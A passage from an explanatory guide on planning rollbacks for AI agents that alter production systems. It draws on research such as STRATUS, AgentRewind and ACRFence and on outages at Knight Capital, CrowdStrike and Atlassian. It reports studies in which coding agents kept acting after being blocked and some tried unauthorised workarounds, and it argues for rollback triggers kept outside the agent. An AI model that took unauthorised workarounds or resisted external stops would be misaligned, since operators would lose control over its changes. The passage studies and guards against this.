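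These percentages apply to a single period. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 10% if the gate applies the first rule to 30 separate minutes, and to about 11% if it applies the second rule to 15 two-minute periods. Longer monitoring also makes misses rarer, because a steady fault has a 2.3% chance of going undetected under the first rule twice in a row. A plan therefore has to state both the limit and how long the trigger stays active.

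The Poisson assumption also underestimates false alarms, because real failures tend to come in clusters. A two-second network interruption makes about 20 requests fail and triggers both rules, although nothing is wrong with the change. Requiring the failures to be spread over at least 20 seconds would filter out such an interruption, but it would slow the response to a real collapse.

By the same arithmetic, the shop's trigger is too sensitive at night. The shop has roughly seven checkouts in five minutes, already too few to confirm success, so a single failure exceeds the plan's limit of 2%. At the usual failure rate of 0.2%, there is about a 21% chance of at least one failure between 02:00 and 03:30, so the trigger could reverse a fifth of healthy migrations. The test orders proposed for the success signal would help with this too. At one a second, the shop would have 300 orders in five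 minutes, with 0.6 expected failures at the usual rate and 6 at a rate of 2%. These numbers match the first row of the table, so a limit of four failures would have the same error rates.

### STRATUS: commit only if the system is no worse

An agent that repairs an outage can't use a fixed error limit so easily, because the system is already failing when it starts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, propose a relative trigger. Their system has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a repair. It gives each state s of the cloud service a severity,

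μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|,

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service-level agreements and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity.

In each transaction, the repair agent records the current state, s_pre, as a checkpoint, then runs a series of commands that produces a new state, s_post. If the system hasn't crashed and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre), the agent commits the changes, which means it keeps them. Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores the checkpoint. This guarantees that if the failure began with severity b, no state between transactions is worse than b. Chen and colleagues call this guarantee *transactional no-regression*.

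The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. Only one agent at a time can change the system.
2. The undo restores the checkpoint exactly, which the paper calls *faithful undo*.
3. A transaction has a maximum number of commands, set to 20 in the tests.

The proof is by induction. At the start the severity is b, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at some later point. If an agent only reads data, the state doesn't change. If the repair agent commits, the new severity is at most the old one. If it aborts, the undo restores the old state. In each case the severity is still at most b. The induction uses only the first two assumptions, while the third limits how long the system can stay in the middle of a repair.

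Three of the paper's examples show what can happen there:

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity that other agents see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 12 → 9 |
| Upgrade a service by stopping and restarting it | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 15 → 11 |
| The same with a faulty software image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort | 15 → 15 |

The intermediate values are hidden from the other agents, but customers are still exposed to them. In the third case, the outage becomes twice as severe before the undo begins, and the guarantee still holds. A recovery plan could add a limit that applies during the transaction. A limit of 20 would stop the faulty upgrade at 24 and allow the first repair, but it would also stop the good upgrade at 22. A limit of 23 would stop only the faulty upgrade, though nobody could have known that number beforehand.

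The proof also assumes that reading is harmless, but a failing service can get worse on its own while an agent reads its logs. The guarantee therefore limits how much the agents add to an outage, not how bad the outage gets. For the same reason, the rule can reject a good repair if something unrelated breaks at the same moment.

The most demanding assumption is that the software can undo actions faithfully. It blocks commands identified as irreversible and replaces some others, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult when an application has its own internal state or has contacted outside systems.

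They tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, all old models by now, on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks. To find out how much the undo contributes, they ran the GPT-4o version with parts switched off:

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then try again | 9 solved | 9 solved |
| Try again without undo | 3 solved | 9 solved |
| One attempt only | 2 solved | 2 solved |

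Undoing a failed attempt before retrying made a large difference for STRATUS on AIOpsLab, because a second attempt rarely succeeded while the changes from the first were still in place. It made no difference on ITBench, where restarting the affected program cleared the simulated fault in eight problems, so there was little to undo. The AIOpsLab result is encouraging but comes from 13 problems. STRATUS also needed at least one retry in more than 80% of them, and in a live service customers would have experienced each failed attempt.

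Later tests use stronger models and harder failures. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, alongside the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, on 90 problems. The combinations of agent and model repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures. These figures compare whole agents, so they don't isolate the value of undo. Two conditions in the benchmark make triggers harder to set. One is noise, such as a program that crashes briefly and recovers on its own. The other is the *metastable failure*, which continues after its cause has gone. In one problem, a short burst of load makes every request time out and repeat, which keeps the service overloaded. Reversing the last change may not end such a failure. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that describes the STRATUS guarantee as a rollback mechanism, found that the evidence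 for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nobody stopped a faulty program for 45 minutes. No AI was involved, but the program acted faster than people could follow, as AI agents do. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

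Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When marked orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market without recording that it had already filled the customers' orders. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

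Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails weren't designed as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected. The limit could have served as a trigger, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show limits and lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading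 group.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so those orders activated Power Peg on these servers too. Going back to the old software would have been safe only if the orders had also stopped carrying the marker.

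The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. A recovery plan can usefully separate stopping a system from reversing its actions. Knight could have disconnected the servers without diagnosing the fault, which would have given its engineers time to work out what a complete rollback involved. The shop's plan correctly begins its rollback by stopping the agent's writes.

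### Whether agents persist for too long

Knight's engineers had no rule to follow and were under extreme pressure. An agent feels no such pressure in any obvious sense, but it may not abandon a failing plan more easily than people do. Experiments on escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue a failing course because of what one has already put into it, give mixed results.

The most relevant test is Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which gave agents questions to answer by searching a small collection of invented documents. Some agents began with a record of ten earlier steps that followed a dead end. Others began with an equally long record about neutral documents, which separates the effect of failed work from that of a long text. The dead end made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. The rate fell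 by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of them, including 15 for Claude Opus 5, and from 87% to 23.5% for the eighth, Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 didn't change.

Describing the failed work in the record as the agent's own, rather than someone else's, made no detectable difference. Personal responsibility for the first decision is one of the classic explanations for why people persist with a failing approach. For agents, the record alone seems to be enough, so a second agent that takes over with the full log of a failed migration may continue with the same approach.

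Some other models show no such tendency when they decide alone. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, asked OpenAI's o4-mini to divide $20 million between two divisions of a company. When the division it had chosen earlier did badly, the model gave it only $4.65 million on average. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that past spending had no effect on gpt-oss-120B under any condition, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. However, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B persisted excessively with its goals, to about the same degree as people do.

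The setting can matter more than the model. When Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini decide together as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy only advised the other. In another version, the model played an executive whose reputation and savings depended on a failing division, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. That prompt strongly encouraged escalation, so the result may reflect role-playing more than bad judgment. The result for equals is more worrying for anyone planning to have a group of agents vote on a rollback.

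Coding agents often keep going after they have evidence that they are blocked. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put obstacles into programming tasks that only a person could remove, such as files the agent had no permission to change. Eight models typically had enough evidence of the obstacle after seven or eight steps but made another 39 calls on average, and 34% of the runs continued until they reached the limit of 80 steps. Some agents tried unauthorised workarounds, and all those the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence of the obstacle. Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%.

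One model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, rarely used the handoff tool. The researchers therefore added a monitor outside the model that used fixed rules to detect patterns of failure in the tool outputs and remind the agent to consider a handoff. Handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of the blocked runs, and repairs completed after a script had removed the obstacle rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Even with the reminder, most runs did not end in a handoff, so a rollback trigger should not leave the decision to the agent.

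The trigger should run outside the agent. The gate, which already checks the measurements against the plan, should also revoke the agent's write access and start the reversal. STRATUS does this only in part. Its undo agent works mechanically through a list of recorded changes, but its repair agent applies the rule for committing. The shop's agent may suggest limits while it drafts the plan. Once the migration has started, it should not be able to raise a limit or postpone the deadline, because its reasoning is then most likely to depend on the work it has already done.

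### When a fixed trigger misfires

Fixed rules do misfire, because nobody can foresee every situation and a rule may be wrong a few hours after it is written. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, some faults cleared after two failed calls. With the handoff tool available, ten runs gave up on such a fault without having changed any code, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. That model's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A requirement to retry three times before handing over would have prevented these failures, but whoever writes the rules has to think of it beforehand.

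Misfires also make up a larger share of rollbacks as agents improve. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are faulty. In 1,000 changes, the rule of four failures in 60 seconds catches about 42 of the 50 faulty ones and reverses three healthy ones. If 0.5% are faulty, it catches four of the five faulty ones and still reverses three healthy ones, so more than 40% of the rollbacks are mistakes. People may then stop taking the trigger seriously. Google warns that operators disable or ignore canary checks that are too noisy.

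How much this matters depends on how disruptive a rollback is. For the shop, an unnecessary rollback takes about 25 minutes and delays the next attempt until the following Sunday, while a missed fault could send parcels to garbled addresses. The shop can therefore tolerate several unnecessary rollbacks for each fault it catches. Where the reversal is itself dangerous, as it was at Knight, the trigger should do less, such as stopping the agent's writes, keeping the current state and calling the handoff owner. A loss of monitoring data is a good candidate for this milder response, since it doesn't show whether the table is damaged.

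Unforeseen conditions are a better argument against relying on thresholds alone than against setting triggers in advance. Knight had no threshold that covered Power Peg, a function it had abandoned nine years earlier. A rule to disconnect the new system unless someone confirmed within the first minute that its outgoing orders matched its incoming ones would have worked even if nobody had thought of Power Peg.

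The plan can leave some room for discretion if it defines the limits. Google's rule for freezing changes lists its exceptions, so a team with an urgent security fix doesn't have to argue for one during an outage. The shop could let Tom Reid, but not the agent, postpone the 03:30 deadline once, by 20 minutes, provided that every row matches and the checkout error rate is below 0.5%. If a rollback that began at 03:50 ran into trouble, he would hear about it by 04:30, half an hour before the courier export.

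## Carrying out the rollback, and outages in which it failed

Suppose the shop's checkout errors pass the limit at 02:40. The gate stops the agent's writes, and the rollback begins. Software can either go back through a record of the agent's actions and undo each one, or change whatever no longer matches a description of the earlier state.

### Undoing steps and restoring a declared state

The first method uses an *undo stack*. Before each action, the software adds an entry with the old value and the command that would restore it. During a rollback, it takes entries from the top, so it undoes the latest action first. This order matters even for a single field. If an agent changes a postcode from 4058 to 4051 and then to 4001, the first entry holds 4058 and the second holds 4051. Undoing the second change first restores the original 4058, whereas the opposite order would leave the field at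 4051. Sagas also offset their steps in reverse order.

An undo stack can reverse only the effects recorded in it. If a command also sends an e-mail or starts another program, and that effect isn't recorded, it survives the rollback. The software can also crash after adding an entry but before taking the action, so each undo step should first check whether there is anything to undo.

The second method is *reconciliation*, which Terraform carries out when an engineer restores and applies an old configuration. Terraform makes the servers match that configuration, whatever caused them to differ, so it also corrects changes that no log contains. But it removes other people's changes along with the agent's, such as memory someone added for a sale.

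Reconciliation goes wrong if two programs treat different descriptions as current. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that summarises several operators' reports, describes a case at Amazon on the night of 19 to 20 October 2025. Amazon ran two copies of a program that maintained DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses. One copy stalled, then resumed and applied an old plan. The other had already applied a newer plan, and its clean-up then deleted the record that had just gone live. DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, was down for nearly three hours, and the effects on other services lasted about fourteen.

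Amazon could truthfully have claimed beforehand that either copy could put a plan into effect, but not that two copies working at once would leave a usable record. An agent that restores an old configuration while someone else is repairing the same system runs a similar risk, so the gate should let only one of them make changes at a time. The gate can't simply reject old configurations, because a rollback applies one on purpose. One solution is to issue the old content under a new version number, so that every program treats it as the latest.

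The gap between three and fourteen hours also matters for the shop's plan, because its 25-minute estimate covers the table and the software but not the time that order e-mails and other dependent systems need to catch up.

### Later work lost in a restore

A rollback can destroy work that people have done since an agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a small text file. In some tests, a second edit followed the agent's, representing a colleague's legitimate work. The simplest method restores the saved file. A more cautious version does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a *three-way merge*, uses the saved text to remove the agent's change while keeping the colleague's, provided the two don't overlap.

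| After the agent's edit | Write back the whole file | Write back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edit | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| An edit to another paragraph | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Stops and changes nothing, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed, later work kept, 4 of 4 |
| An edit to the same line | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Stops and changes nothing, 4 of 4 | Stops and changes nothing, 4 of 4 |

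Writing back the whole file therefore erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had made edits. The merge saved that work in four cases and left the decision to a person in the other four. The cases in each group of four use the same text with different characters and line endings, so the results show how the procedures behave but are little evidence of how often they would succeed on real files. The edits were also made one after another, and none were made while the restore ran. An edit during the restore would be harder to handle.

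Stopping the rollback protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake in place. If several people edit the same document, the plan should allow for some rollbacks ending with a person choosing between two versions of a line.

In a more troubling test with SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The new row was lost, but the database matched its starting state exactly, so a check that compares the restored system with the snapshot would have found no error. The shop therefore needs a second check that the restored table contains every registration since 01:00.

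Other undo commands left something behind or did nothing. When the agent created a table that numbers its own rows, deleting the table left an empty internal table that had not been there before. SQLite's ROLLBACK command couldn't undo a write, because it cancels only unfinished transactions and the agent's tool had already completed the change.

A conditional update using the saved value did work, such as "set customer 12's postcode back to 4058 if it is still 4051". It repaired the row and left a later edit to another row alone. When someone had since changed the same row, the command matched nothing and the newer value stayed. The shop could use the same approach if only a few hundred addresses are wrong, since it wouldn't have to remove and then restore everyone else's changes.

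In Git, an instruction to undo "the last commit" failed if a colleague had committed something after the agent. It took back the colleague's commit, though not their file on disk, and left the agent's mistaken commit in place. A plan avoids this problem if it identifies the agent's commit by its unique number and stops if another commit has followed. Git also lets programmers set aside one version of a file for the next commit while they continue to edit it. When the two versions differed, the documented way of reversing a reset brought back the wrong one.

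### Rewind, repair and replay

The shop's plan restores the snapshot and then replays the changes customers made after it. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an early system of this kind, an e-mail server with an undo function for its administrators. The undo has three steps. *Rewind* returns the whole system, including its operating system, to a snapshot. In the *repair* step, the administrator fixes the cause of the trouble, for example a badly configured spam filter. *Replay* then sends the repaired system every user request received since the snapshot.

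The log records what users asked for, not what the server did in response. For the shop, the rollback depends on this difference. Suppose a customer registers at 02:10. A log of changed rows would contain the new row in layout 8, which version 3.14 of the shop's software couldn't read, and the address in it might be garbled. A log of requests would contain the form the customer filled in, which version 3.14 can process. The database's own log, which makes point-in-time recovery possible, records changed rows. Replaying it past the start of the migration would also repeat the agent's changes.

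Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the replay uses a corrected spam filter, a message that someone has read may disappear. Brown and Patterson's server therefore keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. If something is missing or different, the server puts an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user had deleted a message whose text the replay changed, the server cancels the deletion and lets the user decide again, because the first decision may have been based on the old text.

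The replay doesn't deliver a message if the sender has already received a final notice that it could not be delivered, since the sender may have phoned instead. The server first sends only a provisional warning and delays the final notice, typically by four hours. An administrator who corrects a mistake within that time can still deliver the message normally. An agent that rejects orders could delay its final rejections in the same way, provided customers are told that their orders are being checked.

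Brown and Patterson timed the rewind and replay of half an hour of peak traffic from 10,000 simulated users. The rewind took almost ten minutes, mostly because their storage system had to copy files so that the undo could itself be undone. The system's built-in restore, which can't be reversed, took eight seconds. The replay took about 23 minutes, because the server replayed about 8.8 requests a second and they had originally arrived at 6.7 a second.

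A service that stays open during the replay falls further behind while it catches up:

time to catch up = requests waiting / (replay rate − arrival rate).

At 6.7 requests a second, about 12,000 arrive in half an hour. If new ones keep arriving at that rate and have to queue, clearing the backlog takes 12,000 / (8.8 − 6.7) seconds, or roughly 95 minutes. This estimate is too high for the e-mail server, which makes incoming mail wait but refuses most other changes during an undo. The shop has it easier because it has so few customers at night, but the same migration at noon would need a much larger allowance.

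The experiments measured speed and storage and didn't test whether administrators recover from more mistakes with the tool than without it. To set up the method for e-mail, Brown and Patterson had to define 13 kinds of request, and the e-mail part of the program took about two months of one person's time. An agent with several hundred tools would need far more definitions, which is a reason to reserve full replay for the few systems where losing later work would do the most harm.

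### When other changes have followed

Program code raises the same problem on a larger scale. If an agent's faulty change was the first of forty that day, restoring yesterday's version also removes the other thirty-nine. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code.

Besides fixing forward, they recommend the *feature flag*, a switch that turns off one function without replacing the rest of the software. It can take effect almost at once and leaves the other thirty-nine changes in place. But as paddo points out, a switch helps only if someone built it beforehand, since adding one during an outage requires the kind of release the team wants to avoid. Switching back to old code also fails if that code reads a database column that someone has deleted.

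This suggests a better design for the shop's migration. The agent could add the three new address fields and fill them in, but keep the old field. Checkout would read the new fields while a flag is on. Rolling back would only require switching the flag off, which takes seconds and doesn't touch the customer table. The shop would delete the old field some weeks later, as a separate action with its own plan. Until then, the software must write every customer's change of address to both the old and new fields. If it misses some, the old field will be out of date when a rollback needs it.

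### Restoring the agent as well

The rollback described so far changes the shop's systems but not the agent. Many agent programs can also return the agent to an earlier point in its conversation, for example after a crash. The restored agent may then repeat something it has already done, because it has no memory of doing it.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference number, and the bank carries out the transfer. The agent then crashes while asking for a receipt, the software restores it to the moment before the payment, and it pays again. Banks and payment services normally catch such repeats by looking for a reference number they have seen before, but the restored agent generates a new one, so the bank treats the second transfer as a separate payment.

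Zheng and colleagues reproduced this on a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. Ten runs with one model don't show how often this happens in practice, though the cause is general. The usual protection against duplicates assumes that a program will send exactly the same request when it tries again, but a language model may word the request differently each time. Zheng and colleagues also collected user reports of repeated actions and related faults from 12 agent frameworks, and found that none of the frameworks guarantees an action will happen only once.

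The paper's proposed remedy is to keep a record of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with that record. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier answer and the action would not be repeated. If it differs, say in the recipient, the software would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this, and the second model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) adds a computer-checked specification of how agents should resume, a comparison of five frameworks and a working repair. A recovery plan can remove much of the risk more simply by specifying the reference number in advance, such as "refund for order 77, first attempt", so that the agent doesn't have to make one up.

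Restoring the agent also has advantages. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent choose an earlier point in its work. It then restores the conversation and the files in the agent's working folder to that point, and adds a short note by the agent on what went wrong.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of them, including six deliberately damaged files that had to stay damaged. It ran the cataloguing tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 further attempts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs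 and finished the task.

Zhuang and colleagues compared versions of the system on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, which is no longer a current model:

| What the software restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carries on | 62.2% |
| Conversation and files, with a note on the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files, but no note | 51.2% |
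| Conversation and note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback at all. The worst returned the agent's conversation to an earlier point but left the files as they were, so the agent worked from a description of the folder that was no longer true, much like the Gemini agent that proceeded as though its new folder existed. A plan that restores an agent should therefore also restore the systems it was working on to the same moment, or give the agent a clear account of what has changed since.

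These tasks suit the method because Zhuang and colleagues designed them, and because the agent learned after each failed submission which requirement it had missed. That feedback isn't guaranteed in a live system. On an existing set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also doesn't undo requests to outside services. It reads the results of requests made before the chosen point from the log, so it doesn't repeat them. But if the agent paid someone after that point, the payment stands, and only the note can keep the agent from paying again.

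After a rollback, the agent should remember some of its failed attempt but not all of it. Xiao and Yu found in their experiments that a record of failed work makes most models slower to change course, which is an argument for removing it. But without any note, the agent may make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps lessons about how the environment behaves and drops statements about its current state, since the rollback may have made those false. The software returns to the latest point at which the cause of the failure is absent, so the agent loses as little good work as possible. It raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over comparable methods.

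### CrowdStrike: a correction that could not arrive

Rollbacks of ordinary software releases often work. According to paddo, the payment company Stripe released new versions of its payment interfaces 5,978 times in one year and automatically reversed 1,100 of them, while staying available more than 99.999% of the time. The two outages below are exceptions, and in both the operator knew within about 75 minutes what it had to reverse.

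At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for its Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. It withdrew the update at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between a rule in the update, which examined 21 pieces of data, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside the list and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February, but all earlier rules, including those used in CrowdStrike's tests, accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor had not tried to read it.

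The withdrawal protected computers that came online after 05:27. But part of the sensor loads while Windows is starting, and a computer that keeps crashing at that stage may never run long enough to download a correction. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company and its customers began by repairing machines by hand, and automated methods were available from 22 July. More than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, close to the normal level. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly affected customers recovered.

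Before the release, CrowdStrike could truthfully have claimed that it could stop an update from spreading further, but not that it could reverse the update on a computer the update had disabled. Customers could take the precaution of running an older version of the sensor software, but this didn't help because that choice didn't apply to this kind of update.

CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of fields, begun to release such updates in stages, and let customers decide when to accept them. Releasing in stages reduces the number of machines that need repair by hand, but each repair is as difficult as before. If the first stage had contained one in a thousand of the eight million machines, about 8,000 would have needed repair. Making repairs easier requires a reversal that runs on the affected machine, like the Juniper router's automatic return to its old settings. An agent that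 changes network settings, logins or start-up files needs the same kind of reversal.

### Atlassian: backups without a way to restore several hundred customers

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. On 5 April 2022, it set out to remove an outdated add-on from its customers' sites. The team that requested the removal supplied identifiers for entire sites instead of for the add-on, and the deletion program accepted either kind without a warning. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, the program deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers (Atlassian, 2022).

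Several of the safeguards discussed earlier were in place. A colleague had reviewed the script but concentrated on which command it called and didn't check the identifiers. The script had passed a test in the staging environment, where those identifiers didn't exist. Atlassian had even run it on 30 real sites first, without trouble. But the list for those 30 dated from before the misunderstanding and contained the right identifiers, so the trial couldn't reveal the wrong ones in the list for the remaining sites.

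Monitoring raised no alarm, because deleting a site is a normal operation. The first customer complained at 07:46, while the script was still running. Atlassian knew the cause by 08:53. It restored the first customers on 8 April and the last on 18 April, up to 14 days after the deletion.

Atlassian had sound backups but no quick procedure for putting several hundred selected customers back into databases that everyone else was still using. It could return its databases to almost any moment in the previous 30 days, and it reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. For 57 customers, it first restored some data from older copies and had to recover the rest later. It had practised restoring a single site, and it could restore all customers to a new environment. To restore only the selected customers, staff had to extract each one's data from the shared backups and put it back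 piece by piece.

Atlassian's first method created a new site for each deleted one. This gave every site a new identifier, so staff also had to update the many other records that contained the old one. The process had about 70 steps and took 48 hours per batch. At that rate, the work would have lasted three weeks. On 9 April, Atlassian's engineers proposed reusing the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps. The new method took about 12 hours per site, with many sites in progress at once.

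| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | New | Original |
| Steps | About 70, mostly one after another | More than 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours per batch | About 12 hours per site |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |

Someone listing the prior state can easily overlook an identifier because it seems to be only a label. Here it determined how long the recovery took. If an agent deletes a customer record and recreates it under a new number, orders and invoices that refer to the old number will no longer link to it, even if every other field is correct.

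Before the outage, Atlassian could truthfully have claimed that it could restore any one site with very little data loss, or everything at once. But it had no tested procedure for restoring 883 sites, so it could not have honestly estimated how long that would take. It met its target for data loss but missed its target for recovery time. A recovery plan that read "backups exist, restore tested" would have had the same gap and still passed most reviews.

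The plan therefore has to state how long it would take to restore all the items the agent will change. The script deleted about 38 sites a minute, far faster than anyone could restore them. An agent can work in batches small enough for the team to restore in an acceptable time, and wait for a check after each batch. If the shop's staff can rebuild 20 customer accounts in an hour, and customers can go without their accounts for an hour at most, the agent should delete no more than 20 before waiting for a check.

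After the outage, Atlassian decided to require soft deletion for customer data, with a tested rollback plan for each deletion. According to its progress report, by November 2022 it had reduced the number of services that can carry out deletions and was preparing a delay before whole sites are deleted.

These measures cover Atlassian's own mistakes. Atlassian's current description of its backups excludes destructive changes that customers make themselves, such as overwriting fields with a script or deleting a project. The same rule would presumably apply to an agent working in a customer's account. Whoever gives an agent write access to such a service needs a separate copy of the data, even though the provider keeps good backups.

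## Naming the person who takes over

Suppose the rollback of the shop's customer table stops partway with an error at 03:00. The plan now depends on Tom Reid, the database engineer on call. It gives his name and pager number, but he may be asleep, locked out of the backup account or unaware of what the agent has already tried.

### One person in charge at a time

The usual way of organising an emergency response comes from the Incident Command System, which firefighters created for wildfires in 1968 and technology companies later adapted to computer failures, according to Google's *Incident Response*. In Google's version, an incident commander directs the response and assigns the work. An operations lead repairs the system, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. The commander does any job that nobody else has taken on, so in a small team one person may do all of them.

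Only the operations team should change the system during an incident. Google's *Managing Incidents* illustrates this with an invented outage in which an engineer is trying to repair a failing service. A colleague deploys his own fix without telling her, and the last working servers restart and fail. An agent that kept trying repairs after calling for help would make the same mistake. The gate should therefore keep the agent's write access off until the person in charge restores it.

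Command passes from one person to another only if both say so. The outgoing commander asks, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person firmly agrees. Everyone else working on the incident then hears who is in charge.

An agent's call for help needs the same confirmation. Knight Capital's system sent staff 97 e-mails about its fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The gate should keep calling people until Tom Reid accepts the job. Once he accepts, the gate should tell anyone else it has called, or two engineers may start restores at the same time.

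Tom should be free to pass command to someone better placed, because the first person to answer isn't always the best one to lead. In one outage of Google's Kubernetes Engine, a service for running software, customers in Europe couldn't create new clusters. The London engineer who received the first alert at 06:41 became commander by default. For about two hours, several people investigated separately, without coordinating. After 09:10 she handed command to a more experienced colleague in Seattle and led the technical work herself. The team found a plausible cause at 09:56 and ended the outage at 12:11. Google says the formal structure should have started earlier, although one case can't show how much time that would have saved.

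### The owner's entry at three in the morning

A fuller entry for the shop's plan might look like this:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Tom Reid, by pager, then by phone. Accepted the job on Friday. |
| Deputy | Nadia Khan, developer. Has restored the table from the written instructions. |
| Response deadline | Five minutes each. If neither accepts within ten minutes, the gate closes the shop and calls the head of operations. |
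| Authority | May stop the agent, close the shop, delay the courier and buy emergency support from the hosting provider. |
| Access | Own logins to the database, backup account and monitoring system, all tried at 01:30. |
| While waiting | The agent changes nothing and keeps its report up to date. The courier export stays on hold. |

The person who takes over may need permission to spend money. Alexey Grigorev had to buy a faster support plan around midnight to get his database back, and many employees couldn't do that without asking someone.

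Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for urgent or user-facing services and 30 minutes for the rest. These times follow from the reliability target. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so it will miss its target if the engineer needs 20 minutes to reach a computer.

For the shop, the courier export at 05:00 sets the limit. In the slowest case discussed earlier, the rollback starts at 03:30 and the gate pages Tom at 04:10. If he and his deputy each have five minutes to accept, one of them will have accepted by 04:20 or the gate will have closed the shop. If they each have 30 minutes, the gate won't page the deputy until 04:40, and she could accept as late as 05:10, ten minutes after the export.

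Many Google teams keep a second engineer on call for pages the first one misses. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance on what people should do when agents fail, warns against manual procedures that only one or two people can carry out. By that standard, the shop should train a third person. Google calculates that a single site needs at least eight engineers to keep two on call around the clock without anyone spending more than a quarter of their time on call. A shop with three engineers can't do that, but it can cover the few nights when an agent runs a migration.

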